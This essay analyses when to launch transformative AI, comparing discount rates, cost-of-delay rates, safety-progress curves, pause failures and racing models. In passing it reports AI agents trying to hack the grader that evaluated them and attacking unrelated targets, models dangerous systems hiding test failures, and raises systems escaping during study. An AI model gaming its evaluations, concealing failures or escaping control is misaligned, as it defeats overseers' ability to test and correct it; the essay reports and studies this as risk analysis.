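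Discounting accounts for the jump from 54 to 98 percent. At 3 percent a year, an expected 1,400 years of life counts for about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and an expected 40 years for about 18. With discounting, success less than doubles the value of a life instead of multiplying it by 35. The 54 percent limit is probably too high, because assuming a constant death rate of 2.5 percent overstates how many people die early. If everyone had exactly 40 years left, the limit would be about 42 percent.

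Counting only people now alive makes no difference in the third row, but only because a 3 percent discount rate already gives future generations little weight. At 0.2 percent, a planner who counted all generations would accept an extinction risk of about 4 percent for growth, while people now alive would still accept about 16 percent. With no discounting, the planner would accept no risk, because Jones assumes that the future is endless and the gain from growth is finite. His models also treat a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He accepts that many people see these as different, and that accounting for this difference could lower the acceptable risks.

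### A discount rate of 48 percent

Fast growth produces a very high discount rate of another kind. In a model like Growiec and Prettner's, one more unit of consumption in year t has a value today of e^(−ρt) × C(t)^(−θ). The first factor is pure time preference, and the second is the falling value of consumption as people get richer. If consumption grows at the rate g, the product shrinks each year at the rate

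ρ + θ × g

Economists call this the Ramsey rule, after the mathematician Frank Ramsey. With pure time preference of 3 percent, θ at 1.5 and growth of 30 percent, the rate is 3 + 1.5 × 30 = 48 percent a year. With no pure time preference, it would still be 45 percent. At 48 percent, an extra dollar a year from now is worth about 62 cents today, and an extra dollar in ten years is worth less than one cent.

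The Ramsey rate is high because people in the future will be so rich that another dollar will hardly matter to them. That is a good reason to spend more now and save less, but it doesn't make reaching that wealth more urgent. If the Ramsey rate were mistaken for the cost-of-delay rate, a cost of 48 percent, with safety progress of 10 percent a year, would justify a launch at a risk of 82 percent.

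The two rates even move in opposite directions. The next table uses the same growth and discount rates, values a year of life at six years of consumption, and leaves out longer lives. The last column shows what share of a successful launch's value would be lost by delaying it a year.

| θ | Ramsey rate | Cost-of-delay rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 1.8% |
| 1.5 | 48% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 63% | 0.4% |
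| 3 | 93% | 0.2% |

As θ rises, future consumption matters less, so the Ramsey rate rises and the loss from waiting for that consumption falls. With θ at 1.5, a starting risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the planner should wait about 15 years and launch at a risk of 4 percent. With the value of life that Growiec and Prettner use, the loss from a year of delay is only about 0.01 percent, and the best wait is 57 years.

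Longer lives again increase the loss from delay. For people now alive, with today's death rate of 0.76 percent and lifespans of 1,400 years after success, the loss rises from 0.6 percent a year to 1.3 percent. The best wait is then about 8 years, by which time the launch risk is 9 percent. In these cases some delay is still best, but much less than the impersonal view recommends.

Jones does not model the choice of when to launch AI, though he notes that waiting may be best while the risk can still fall. Houlden adds a six-month pause to his first model. He assumes that growth under AI is 30 percent a year and that the pause lowers the yearly extinction risk from 1 percent to either 0.95 or 0.9 percent. The pause makes things worse in most of the cases he tries. It helps only when θ is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9 percent.

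This result is weaker evidence against pausing than it seems. When θ is 2 or more, the planner runs the AI for at most about five years, so the total risk is already 5 percent or less, and cutting it by a tenth removes at most about half a percentage point. Someone who expects a launch risk of 20 percent has far more to gain from the same proportional reduction. In Houlden's cases, the best pause also raises the value of the future by 3.27 percent, while the losses are only around 0.4 percent. Houlden later found an error in a further calculation of the ideal length of a pause, and the corrected version favours pausing in some cases.

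### Paying for safety instead of waiting

Spending on safety might reduce the risk without delaying the benefits. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will develop advanced AI and asks how much safety would be worth to people alive today. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its annual output in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3 percent of people. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual output per person.

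How much to spend then depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In the main case, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, which would happen after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. Optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1 to 0.67 percent. Giving weight to one future generation as large as the present population raises optimal spending to 29.5 percent of output.

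Nobody knows how well spending to reduce the risk would work, so Jones also runs 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions. The best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of output. It is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk is small and money does little to reduce it.

These figures look too high for the risks he assumes. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income and lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point. Jones values a life at about 120 years of consumption, so that reduction is worth only about 0.4 years' consumption. The model appears to include the safety benefit of ten years of spending but only one year of the cost. If it included all ten years of cost, the first dollar spent in the main case would return about 42 cents, and people who cared only about themselves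 should spend nothing.

Even after the correction, the case for spending is strong when the risk is higher. The 15.8 percent figure would be right if the risk started at 10 percent and spending cut it to 6.7 percent. A starting risk of 10 percent isn't extreme, since Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Waiting just under four years could achieve the same reduction if safety progress lowered the risk by 10 percent a year, but almost 3 percent of people now alive would die in the meantime.

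Growiec and Prettner find an even greater willingness to pay. With θ at 1, their planner would permanently give up 87.5 percent of all consumption to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. In an economy growing by 30 percent a year, that sacrifice would leave people only about seven years behind where they would have been without it. The same planner would accept a delay of about eight years to remove the same risk.

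## How the chance of success changes with the length of the delay

The basic timing models of Bostrom and Binder both assume that safety work removes the same fraction of the remaining launch risk every year. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the chance of success rises from 80 percent to 88 percent after five years and 93 percent after ten, and keeps rising with longer delays. Nobody knows whether real progress would follow this pattern. Researchers might run out of ideas, achieve little until more advanced systems exist, or make one developer's system safer while a rival prepares to launch a less safe one. People who agree on how bad a year of delay is can therefore disagree about whether to wait, and much of the dispute over pausing AI is about how the chance of success changes with the length of the delay.

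### Four possible curves

The table compares four cases, all with a starting risk of 20 percent. The columns use the cost-of-delay rates from the impersonal view, Binder's example, today's death rate and Bostrom's death rate. They leave out the value of life before the launch.

| What happens during the delay | One in a billion | 0.1% | 0.76% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk falls by 10% a year indefinitely | 160 years | 29 years | 10 years | 5 months |
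| Half of the removable risk disappears each year, but 10% always remains | 26 years | 6 years | 3 years | 20 months |
| Nothing improves for 5 years, then risk falls by 10% a year | 165 years | 34 years | 15 years | none |
| Risk falls by 10% a year, but a careless rival may launch first | 6 years | 5 years | 2 years | none |

When gains level off, even the most patient planner launches after 26 years, at a risk of 10 percent. Waiting longer would achieve almost nothing, however valuable the future is. In this case, waiting pays only while the part of the risk that research can still remove is large enough. If f is the risk that always remains, the condition is

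r × (p − f) > c × (1 − p)

The third case shows a weakness in the rule that waiting is worthwhile as long as the yearly proportional gain in success exceeds c. The rule depends only on the current gain, which is zero for the first five years, so it favours an immediate launch. But someone with a rate of 0.76 percent does better by waiting 15 years, which preserves 83 percent of the value of a guaranteed success today, compared with 80 percent for launching now. For this person, waiting would still be better if the initial period without gains lasted almost ten years, but not if it lasted longer.

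Dario Amodei (2026), who heads the AI company Anthropic, gives a reason to expect such a curve in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment risks, he writes, was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. If he is right, a year of delay in 2023 would have improved safety much less than a year of delay now.

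In the last case, there is a 3 percent chance each year that a rival launches first, with a 50 percent risk of a bad outcome if it does. The overall chance of a good outcome rises from 80 percent with no delay to a peak of 83 percent with a delay of about five and a half years. By year 20 it has fallen to 76 percent, although the careful developer's system by then has an almost 98 percent chance of being safe. An international agreement that slowly weakens would produce a similar curve, since a signatory might cheat in any given year.

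If k is the yearly chance that the rival launches and q is its launch risk, waiting pays as long as

r × p > c × (1 − p) + k × (q − p)

The last term, the expected harm from being overtaken, can matter far more than the cost of delay. If launching now carries a 20 percent risk, safety work cuts that risk by a tenth each year, and a rival's launch would carry a 50 percent risk, then launching immediately is best once the rival's chance of launching exceeds about 7 percent a year. This holds even if the cost of delay is zero, but it assumes that launching first stops the rival, which might not be true.

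### Slow progress and fast progress

In Bostrom's basic model, an early launch is best when steady progress is either too slow to add much safety or fast enough to remove most of the risk quickly. With a cost-of-delay rate of 0.76 percent and a starting risk of 20 percent, waiting is never worthwhile if progress removes less than about 3 percent of the remaining risk each year. The best wait is longest, at ten and a half years, when progress is about 8 percent a year. It falls to four years at 50 percent and to less than two at 90 percent.

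Two people who both want an early launch may have opposite opinions of safety research. One launches at 20 percent risk because she thinks the research is nearly useless, and the other launches two years later at 0.3 percent because he thinks it works very well. A higher starting risk also makes slow progress more worth waiting for. If the risk starts at 50 percent, the longest justified wait is about 30 years, which occurs when progress is only 2.5 percent a year.

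### Hurrying to the system and then pausing

The speed of progress will probably vary. In a more detailed model, Bostrom divides the time before a launch into two phases. In Phase 1, researchers don't have a system capable of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all or nearly all the intellectual work people can, so they study weaker systems and develop methods that may or may not carry over. Phase 2 lasts from the system's creation until its developers deploy it at scale.

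He expects a burst of progress at the start of Phase 2, which he calls a safety windfall. Researchers can now examine the real system, run it under controlled conditions and use its own abilities to speed up their work. He assumes four stages:

- Very rapid progress lasts for weeks or months.
- Progress remains fast for about another year.
- For several years after that, it is about as fast as in Phase 1.
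- From then on, it is very slow.

The result depends on the size of the windfall. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls at a yearly rate of 80 percent for the first three months. It then falls by 40 percent over the next year, by 10 percent a year for five years, and by 2 percent a year after that. The first three months bring the risk down from 20 to about 13 percent, a larger drop than three years of Phase 1 research would achieve at 10 percent a year.

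| Cost-of-delay rate, per year | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 15 months | 8% |
| 0.76% | 3 years | 7% |
| 0.1% | 6.5 years | 5% |
| One in a billion | nearly 700 years | almost zero |

In Bostrom's own scenarios, the best pause often lasts months or a few years. Those scenarios combine the windfall with a death rate of 2.5 percent and a discount rate of 3 percent a year, both of which shorten the best pause. The bottom row shows that a windfall alone doesn't make long pauses pointless. For someone who cares mainly about the distant future, the slow progress at the end is still worth waiting for, unless the risk stops falling or another danger intervenes.

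The windfall also gives a reason to hurry through Phase 1. If a month of research on the real system is worth a year of research on its predecessors, it makes sense to get the real system sooner and spend some of the time saved studying it. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he lets the decision-maker choose the length of both phases, the best launch date in many scenarios is earlier than it would be without intervention. In one scenario, AGI would arrive after five years by default, but for some levels of starting risk the best plan is to launch it after 1.3 years.

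He adds that the world may become more dangerous just as the pause begins. Systems close to AGI could spread the ability to make biological weapons, enable swarms of autonomous drones, or raise the stakes enough to start a major war. Doubling the death rate in Phase 2 shortens the best pause only modestly, but a larger increase would shorten it more.

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit research group behind *AI 2027*, proposes a much longer delay, putting off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios. That is a ten-year delay for someone who expects the first systems around 2030. At today's death rate, ten years would be the best wait for people now alive if the risk started at 75 percent and fell by a steady 30 percent a year. A long delay can therefore be best even without giving weight to future generations, but only if the starting risk is high and progress continues for a decade.

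### Letting tests decide

The model so far assumes that the developer knows how risky the system is, but in practice safety researchers also have to find this out. In a further version, Bostrom assumes that when the system first exists, its true launch risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, which averages 50 percent. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails the test with a probability equal to its current risk. After each result, the developer updates the risk estimate and decides whether to launch or keep working.

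By the time of the first test, safety work has lowered the average risk from 50 to 40 percent. Because dangerous systems usually fail the test, a pass lowers the estimated risk to 24 percent, while a failure raises it to 64 percent. If the system also passes the second test, the estimate drops to 13 percent, compared with 32 percent without any tests. One pass can therefore lower the estimated risk as much as several years of ordinary safety work.

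The best plan is then to let test results decide the launch date. Developers launch a system early, usually within a year or two, if it keeps passing, and hold it back if it keeps failing. In Bostrom's scenarios, testing always improves the expected outcome, sometimes by shortening the wait and sometimes by lowering the risk at launch. He notes, though, that the tests are usually too crude to distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk, and that they help only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results.

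The model also assumes that a dangerous system doesn't cheat on its tests. Amodei describes a 2026 incident, involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents tried to hack into the grader that evaluated them. If dangerous systems could hide half of their failures, passing the first test would lower the estimated chance that a system is dangerous from 40 percent to only 34 percent. A developer who didn't know about the cheating would put that chance at 24 percent and might launch too early.

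### How a pause can fail

Everything above assumes that people use the extra time for safety work. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. Some of them would waste the time, for example if regulators imposed paperwork that did nothing about the real dangers. A pause that came too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help. If campaigners called for a pause, nobody listened and no catastrophe followed, people might take later warnings less seriously.

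Other failures would make the eventual launch more dangerous than if nobody had paused. Research could move into secret or to less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could shift it into military programmes, where there is less outside oversight and more interest in destructive uses. Chips and algorithms could keep improving while developers trained no new frontier systems, so AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended. This problem, called overhang, would leave society with no experience of the systems in between.

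A pause could also last forever. Bostrom compares the decision to launch with getting into cold water. A swimmer who has resolved to go in thinks "not yet" at the edge, and may think the same a minute later. Even rational people could keep delaying if those in charge were always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and others replaced them by the time they were old. Competition would probably prevent this, but a single dominant developer or a strict world authority would face none.

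Even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent is a serious drawback. If never launching is as bad as a failed launch, a pause with a 5 percent chance of becoming permanent has to raise the chance that a launch succeeds from 80 to more than 84 percent to keep the overall chance of success from falling. But few people who fear extinction from AI would regard the two outcomes as equally bad.

The chance of these failures depends on who pauses. Bostrom prefers that a leading developer pause while it is ahead, because such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. He also says the lead is at most a few months and that it is unclear who holds it. A government moratorium could last longer, but would bring more bureaucracy and a greater risk of military control. A worldwide ban with good verification could stop research from moving abroad, though for the same reason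 it would be the hardest pause to end. He sees more promise in a limited deal, such as one in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

### Why competitors may launch early

A developer that expects its rival to launch soon may not wait even if waiting would greatly reduce the danger. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two competitors whose chance of a successful launch depends on the time τ they have spent on safety research:

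π(τ) = 1 − e^(−λτ)

Here λ is the speed of learning. A launch with no research is certain to fail, and each further year of research raises the chance of success by less than the year before. The risk falls in the same way as in Bostrom's basic model, but starts at 100 percent.

Suppose the winner takes the whole prize, worth V, after paying a development cost I. A failed launch costs each competitor D, whoever caused it. The expected payoffs are

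leader: π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower: −(1 − π) × D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a competitor compares them. Leading is better whenever π × V is greater than I, no matter how large D is. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country survives by holding back, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to do so.

The launch has positive expected value, however, only if π × V exceeds I + (1 − π) × D. In the range between the two thresholds, which Tan calls the suicide region, competitors launch even though they expect to lose by it. If development costs 1, the chance of success is 80 percent and a catastrophe costs 50, a competitor launches when the prize is worth more than 1.25, but launching is worthwhile only above 13.75. Increasing the cost of the catastrophe to 500 raises the second threshold to about 126 and leaves the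 first at 1.25, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the suicide region without changing competitors' behaviour.

Competition can greatly shorten the delay. Suppose the prize is worth 100 times the development cost and research lowers the risk by 10 percent a year. A competitor prefers to lead as soon as the chance of success reaches 1 percent, after about five weeks of research. A developer with no rivals and a cost-of-delay rate of 2.5 percent would wait almost 16 years, until the chance of success was 81 percent.

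This result depends on what each competitor expects the other to do. The catastrophe term cancels because, if the follower doesn't launch, a rival will launch at the same moment with the same level of safety. If the rival would instead spend another year on safety, launching now adds risk. In the example, that year raises the chance of success from 80 to 82 percent, which is worth 1 when the loss from catastrophe is 50 and 10 when it is 500. The prize needed to justify racing rises from 1.25 to 2.5 in the first case and to 13.75 in the second. Fear of catastrophe can therefore restrain a race if each side believes that the other will spend the extra time on safety. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation is stable once the loss from catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first, but argues that it describes the situation before a race has begun.

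Beliefs about safety can also make the race worse. A competitor who thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to launch first, which Tan calls the saviour premium:

D × (π of its own system − π of the rival's system)

With a loss of 50 from catastrophe and chances of success of 80 and 70 percent, the premium is 5, five times the development cost. A competitor that believes it is the safer developer by this margin would launch even if the prize were worth nothing. If both sides believe this about themselves, the people most worried about catastrophe race the hardest. Tan gives Amodei's company as an example of this reasoning. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects that description. He says his strategy is to show that responsible practices work so that other companies adopt them, not to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

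Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause and giving the loser part of the prize. In the first example, the suicide region disappears if the loser receives about 48 percent of the prize. Liability can't compensate anyone after an extinction, but it could still deter a developer who doesn't know whether a failure would be that severe.

Keeping the rival further behind would give the leader more time for safety work. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei backs restrictions on sending advanced chips to China and stronger protection against model theft. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. If this is correct, a pause by the leader shortens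 its lead by less than the length of the pause.

### Promising both safety and speed

The economist Li Gan asks what a regulator can promise when nobody knows how productive safety research is and a rival limits the time available. In the model, the regulator caps the monthly chance of catastrophe and allows no stage of development to come more than 12 months late. The stages run from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

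Operating a model carries a state risk, and training a stronger one carries a transition risk. The monthly hazard is

(danger of operating + danger of advancing × speed) × e^(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. A pause stops the danger of advancing, but the danger of operating the existing model continues.

A lab divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. In the main scenario, if the lab learned nothing about safety, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the lab has to halve the danger almost six times. If it used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or 17.2 months in total. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, for a maximum of 30. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no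 policy can meet both the danger ceiling and the deadline.

One policy that can keep them is to learn first and develop later. For a year, the lab uses all its computing power for safety research and builds nothing stronger, then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so following the path takes an eighth of it instead of half, and almost all the rest can go to safety. This works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. The chance of catastrophe is 2 percent at the assumed productivity and 8 percent at 69 percent of it. At full speed, the chance is 75 percent at the assumed productivity and would be even higher at 69 percent of it.

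Under this policy, customers receive no AI services for the first 30 months. They lose only 13 percent of the value of those services over five years, because the services become far more valuable later. A company would need another source of money to survive such a plan.

All these results depend on judgments about the future. The table shows where the main ones come from.

| Assumption | Value | Origin |
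|---|---|---|
| Length of development at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | AI Futures Project |
| Chance if outside assessors cap each company's risk | about 40% | AI Futures Project |
| Time a rival needs to catch up if the leader stops | about a year | AI Futures Project |
| Number of leading companies | 3 | AI Futures Project |
| Delay that produces the fall from 75% to 40% | 12 months, at the start | Modelling assumption |
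| Growth of computing power | doubles every 6 months | Illustrative assumption |
| Share of the danger that comes from operating models | half | Illustrative assumption |

Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the fall in risk from 75 to 40 percent. In the scenario, a month of research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, which adds up to 64 percent in a year. The large benefit of delay therefore follows from the AI Futures Project's belief that a good safety regime would nearly halve the risk, so it isn't independent evidence for that belief. Gan also notes that other forecasters put the danger much lower, at 25 percent or less. If the ceiling falls in proportion, research has to be just as productive, but a delay can improve safety by less.

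The model differs from Bostrom's on when to pause. A month's pause is worthwhile if it removes more hazard from the rest of development than running the current AI system for that month adds. Early on, the current system is fairly safe and most of the danger lies ahead, so a month of learning helps a lot. At the usual level of safety research, a pause stops being worthwhile about two months before the end of the 18-month period, because the current system is by then too dangerous to keep running. In Bostrom's model, a late pause is the most valuable, partly because a finished system causes no harm until someone launches it. If developers can't study a powerful system without a serious chance that it escapes, the best time to pause is earlier than he suggests.

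The safety windfall makes only a small difference in Gan's model. In one version, safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies. The best time to begin a 12-month pause then moves from the start to month nine, but waiting until month nine lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30 to 27 percent.

If safety research achieves nothing, the effect of delay depends on the method. A permanent limit on the share of computing power used for capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in the main scenario, because the world spends more time with each dangerous model. An early 12-month pause lowers it by 4.7 points, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the lab later passes through the most dangerous stages faster. Bostrom worries about this same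 overhang. The overhang lowers the risk only if advancing twice as fast is no more than twice as dangerous per month, and a rapid leap after a pause could easily be more dangerous than that.

### What the evidence shows about the curve

Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, as Gan points out, so every estimate of how much a year's delay would raise the chance of success is a guess. McAleese guessed in 2022 that each year would add one percentage point, which amounts to a 2 percent relative gain. On Gan's reading, the AI Futures Project expects a year to lower the risk from 75 percent to 40 percent, which would more than double the chance of success. If a year's delay helps about that much, it is worthwhile at any cost-of-delay rate anyone has proposed.

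Part of the gap may reflect how much AI changed in between. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment. According to The Indian Express, he would use the time to improve companies' operations, align models with human values, study what happens inside them and test them more thoroughly. He gives no figure for how much this would lower the chance of catastrophe. He also runs a company that sells these systems, though slowing down would not obviously benefit it commercially.

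Amodei's reasons for changing his mind are evidence about danger more than about the benefits of delay. The first is that AI now speeds up the building of its successors, and the second is the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task. The damage was minimal, but Amodei fears that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. His example shows why time alone isn't enough. If models become more capable faster than they become better aligned, next year's systems will be more dangerous than this year's. Delay helps only if it slows capabilities more than it slows safety research.

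Many people in the industry want more time. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he agrees with Amodei about pacing. The think tank IFP reports that over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Because these people know the systems well, their agreement is some reason to think that waiting would help, but it doesn't show whether a year's delay would remove 2 percent of the risk or half of it.

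Amodei objects to treating AI risk as a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. He thinks the right choices can make it very small, and he opposes a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is unconvinced, and writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate for superintelligence.

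In terms of the four curves, Amodei expects fast gains that bring the risk close to zero, while Mowshowitz expects ordinary care to leave a large risk. Both expect success with today's models, so that success can't settle the disagreement. Evidence that safety methods keep working as models become much stronger would favour Amodei. If methods that worked on one generation kept failing on the next, the case for a brief pause would be weak, because what was learned during it would soon be out of date.

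Amodei wants outside evaluators to have employee-level access inside every leading company, so that they can examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. They could record whether problems become rarer when researchers have more time, although this would not give the probability of a catastrophe. Even a rough lower limit on the productivity of safety research would be useful. In Gan's scenario, a regulator who has to allow for productivity as low as 69 percent of the assumed value can keep both promises only by giving up 13 percent of five years' services. If the regulator could rule out anything below the assumed value, the loss would fall to 4.1 percent, and the time spent learning would fall from twelve months to seven and a half.

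## Whether the cost of delay is a discount rate at all

The formula for the value of a late launch, V(0) × e^(−cT), has the same form as the one economists use for discounting. In a broad sense, then, anyone who finds delay costly has a high discount rate. *Why wait?* (2026), a paper on decisions about waiting in biology, economics and machine learning, describes every such decision using a reward that typically grows with waiting time and a discount function that declines with it. The chance of success is part of the reward, and e^(−cT) is an example of a discount function.

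In the usual economic sense, a discount rate lowers the weight of everything that happens later, including the years after the launch. A cost-of-delay rate, c, applies only to the years of waiting. If c is 2.5 percent, launching a year later loses 2.5 percent of the prize, but a good year a century after the launch can still count as much as an equally good year right after it.

Two people can put the cost of delay at the same yearly rate and still disagree about whether to wait, if the rate is a risk of death for one and a discount rate for the other. Suppose launching transformative AI today would bring a century of success and then a collapse that killed everyone, while ten more years of work would make the success last. The first person doesn't discount the future but has a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year she waits. Waiting gives her an expected 1,090 years of life after the launch,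 compared with about 97 if the launch is today, so she should wait. The second person has no risk of dying during the wait but discounts the future at 2.5 percent a year. For him, the first century makes up 92 percent of the value of an endless future. Launching today keeps that 92 percent, while waiting ten years keeps 78 percent, so he should launch today.

### When impatience is a reason to wait

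Pure time preference, ρ, can even make the best launch date later. Bostrom shows this in the appendices to his paper by adding time preference and a quality ratio, q, to the basic model. The ratio q is how many times better a year of life is after a successful launch than before it.

Discounting reduces the total value of future years in the same way as a risk of death does, so a successful launch is now worth q / (m1 + ρ) years of ordinary life. Another year of waiting gives a person one ordinary year, which is a share (m1 + ρ)/q of that prize. The other gains and losses are the same as in the basic model, except that the prize also loses value by coming a year later. Waiting stops paying when

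(m1 + ρ)/q + r × p = (m0 + ρ) × (1 − p)

which gives the risk at which to launch:

p = [m0 + ρ − (m1 + ρ)/q] / (m0 + ρ + r)

With no time preference and a q of 1, this threshold is the same as in the basic model. The table starts from Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year. It then adds three percentage points a year, either as time preference or as extra deaths before launch.

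| Change to the model | Launch risk if success only lengthens life | Launch risk if it also makes life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| 3 points of time preference | 15.1% | 24.7% |
| 3 points of extra deaths | 33.9% | 34.1% |

Extra deaths always raise the threshold, while time preference lowers it in one column and raises it in the other. With a starting risk of 50 percent, time preference increases the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years if success only lengthens life, but reduces it from 9.2 to 6.7 years if success also makes life twice as good.

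The reason is clearest for someone so impatient that only the coming year matters. Waiting gives this person an ordinary year, while launching gives a year q times as good with probability 1 − p. If success only lengthens life, the extra centuries come too late to matter and the coming year is no better, so any risk is a reason to wait. If success doubles the quality of life at once, the same person would launch at any risk below 50 percent.

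Time preference makes the best launch earlier only if

q > 1 + (m0 − m1)/r

which is about 1.23 with these figures. When life after success is exactly that much better, the threshold is 18.7 percent at every level of time preference. With today's real death rate of 0.76 percent, the turning point falls to about 1.07. Most people who look forward to superintelligence expect it to improve life by more than 7 percent, so for them time preference probably does favour speed. But that is because they expect a better life soon. Someone who mainly wants to live for a thousand years has more reason to hurry the less they discount the future.

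### Whether later years matter less

Many philosophers think nobody should have any pure time preference. Henry Sidgwick held in the nineteenth century that the date of a person's happiness doesn't affect its value, and Frank Ramsey, whose rule economists still use to calculate discount rates, thought that discounting later enjoyments was ethically indefensible.

Yudkowsky made the same case in 2008. He accepted that interest rates and the risk of catastrophe can be reasons to prefer an earlier benefit, but denied that a poor family's clean water matters 5 percent more this year than a similar family's will next year. He compared such a preference to racial discrimination. Compounding makes the problem worse, because at 5 percent a year, sparing one person from torture today would justify torturing 168 people a century from now. At the same rate, saving the philosopher Giordano Bruno from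 the stake in 1600 would have been worth more than 1.2 billion lives in 2008. Hardly anyone accepts that, which suggests that discounting seems natural only to people living at the date it favours.

The economist Robin Hanson replied that people do care less about other times. We do little for our ancestors, although we could honour their wish to be remembered. He saw this as a conflict of interest between generations, which they should settle by making deals in which we invest for our descendants and they agree to remember and revere us. Hanson's observation describes how people behave, but it doesn't show that later lives are worth less. Deals also can't help in the two cases that matter most for the launch date. Someone who dies during the wait can't be compensated, and a launch that kills everyone leaves no descendants to keep the deal.

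Defenders of time preference have also argued that people may morally favour those close to them, as parents favour their children. That may be a good reason to give extra weight to people now alive, but a discount rate is a poor way to do it. A girl born this year may still be alive in 2100. A discount rate of 3 percent would reduce the weight of her life in that year by almost 90 percent, although she is one of the people it is supposed to favour. The person-affecting view avoids this by counting people according to whether they already exist, regardless of when they benefit.

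Another argument for time preference is that without it, the present generation would owe too much to later ones. The economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under plausible assumptions, the present generation would have to save more than two thirds of its income. The launch date raises a similar worry, since on the impersonal view everyone now alive could be required to die waiting for a slightly safer launch. But one can agree that this is too much to require without believing that later lives have less value, because people may have no duty to produce the most value they can.

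Economists also use time preference to avoid infinite sums when they model an infinite future. Any positive rate, even a tiny one, is enough, so this is no reason to choose a high one. *What is the correct intergenerational discount rate?* argues that the rate of time preference should be the same between generations as within them, and that zero is a plausible value for both. It concludes that economics offers no presumption in favour of discounting across generations for most policy issues.

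### A small rate for an unpredictable future

Barnett favors a slightly positive discount rate for a different reason. In a 2025 discussion, he argued that even people who reject pure time preference should account for forecasts getting worse the further ahead they reach. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) adds that this discounting does not come from impatience or indifference to future generations. He argues that since experts disagree about the effects of a housing policy over twenty or thirty years, nobody can credibly claim to know the effects of a policy over billions of years.

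A critic in the 2025 discussion replied that any fixed discount rate becomes absurd over long enough periods. At about half a percent a year, people living 10,000 years ago should have chosen a slightly better meal over the existence of our civilisation. Barnett agreed that there was a decent case for a more flexible rate. He suggested tying it to how much change people expect, so that it would rise until AGI arrived and fall later as technological progress levelled off.

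On the impersonal view, the choice between a discount rate of zero and 1 percent a year can matter more than any fact about AI. Suppose a planner cares about every generation, the starting risk is 20 percent, and safety progress is 10 percent. If success would make the world ten times as good, discounting at 1 percent cuts the best wait from about 160 years to 9. If success would make the world only twice as good, the best wait at that rate is 14 or 15 years.

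If nobody can tell what a delay will do to the far future, the right response is to lower the estimated long-term gain from the delay. A discount rate is a poor substitute because it also shrinks effects that are easy to predict. If everyone dies and nothing replaces humanity, it is fairly certain that there will be no people in 10,000 years. Barnett doubts that AI would leave nothing behind, but that is a claim about AI, not about how much later years matter.

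Barnett's own judgments can also be explained without a discount rate. He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but refuse a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point. Counting the lives of people now alive gives the same answers. The one-year delay would save an expected 820 million people and lose about 62 million. The ten-year delay would save an expected 82 million and lose about 620 million at today's death rate, though Barnett puts the loss at nearly a billion.

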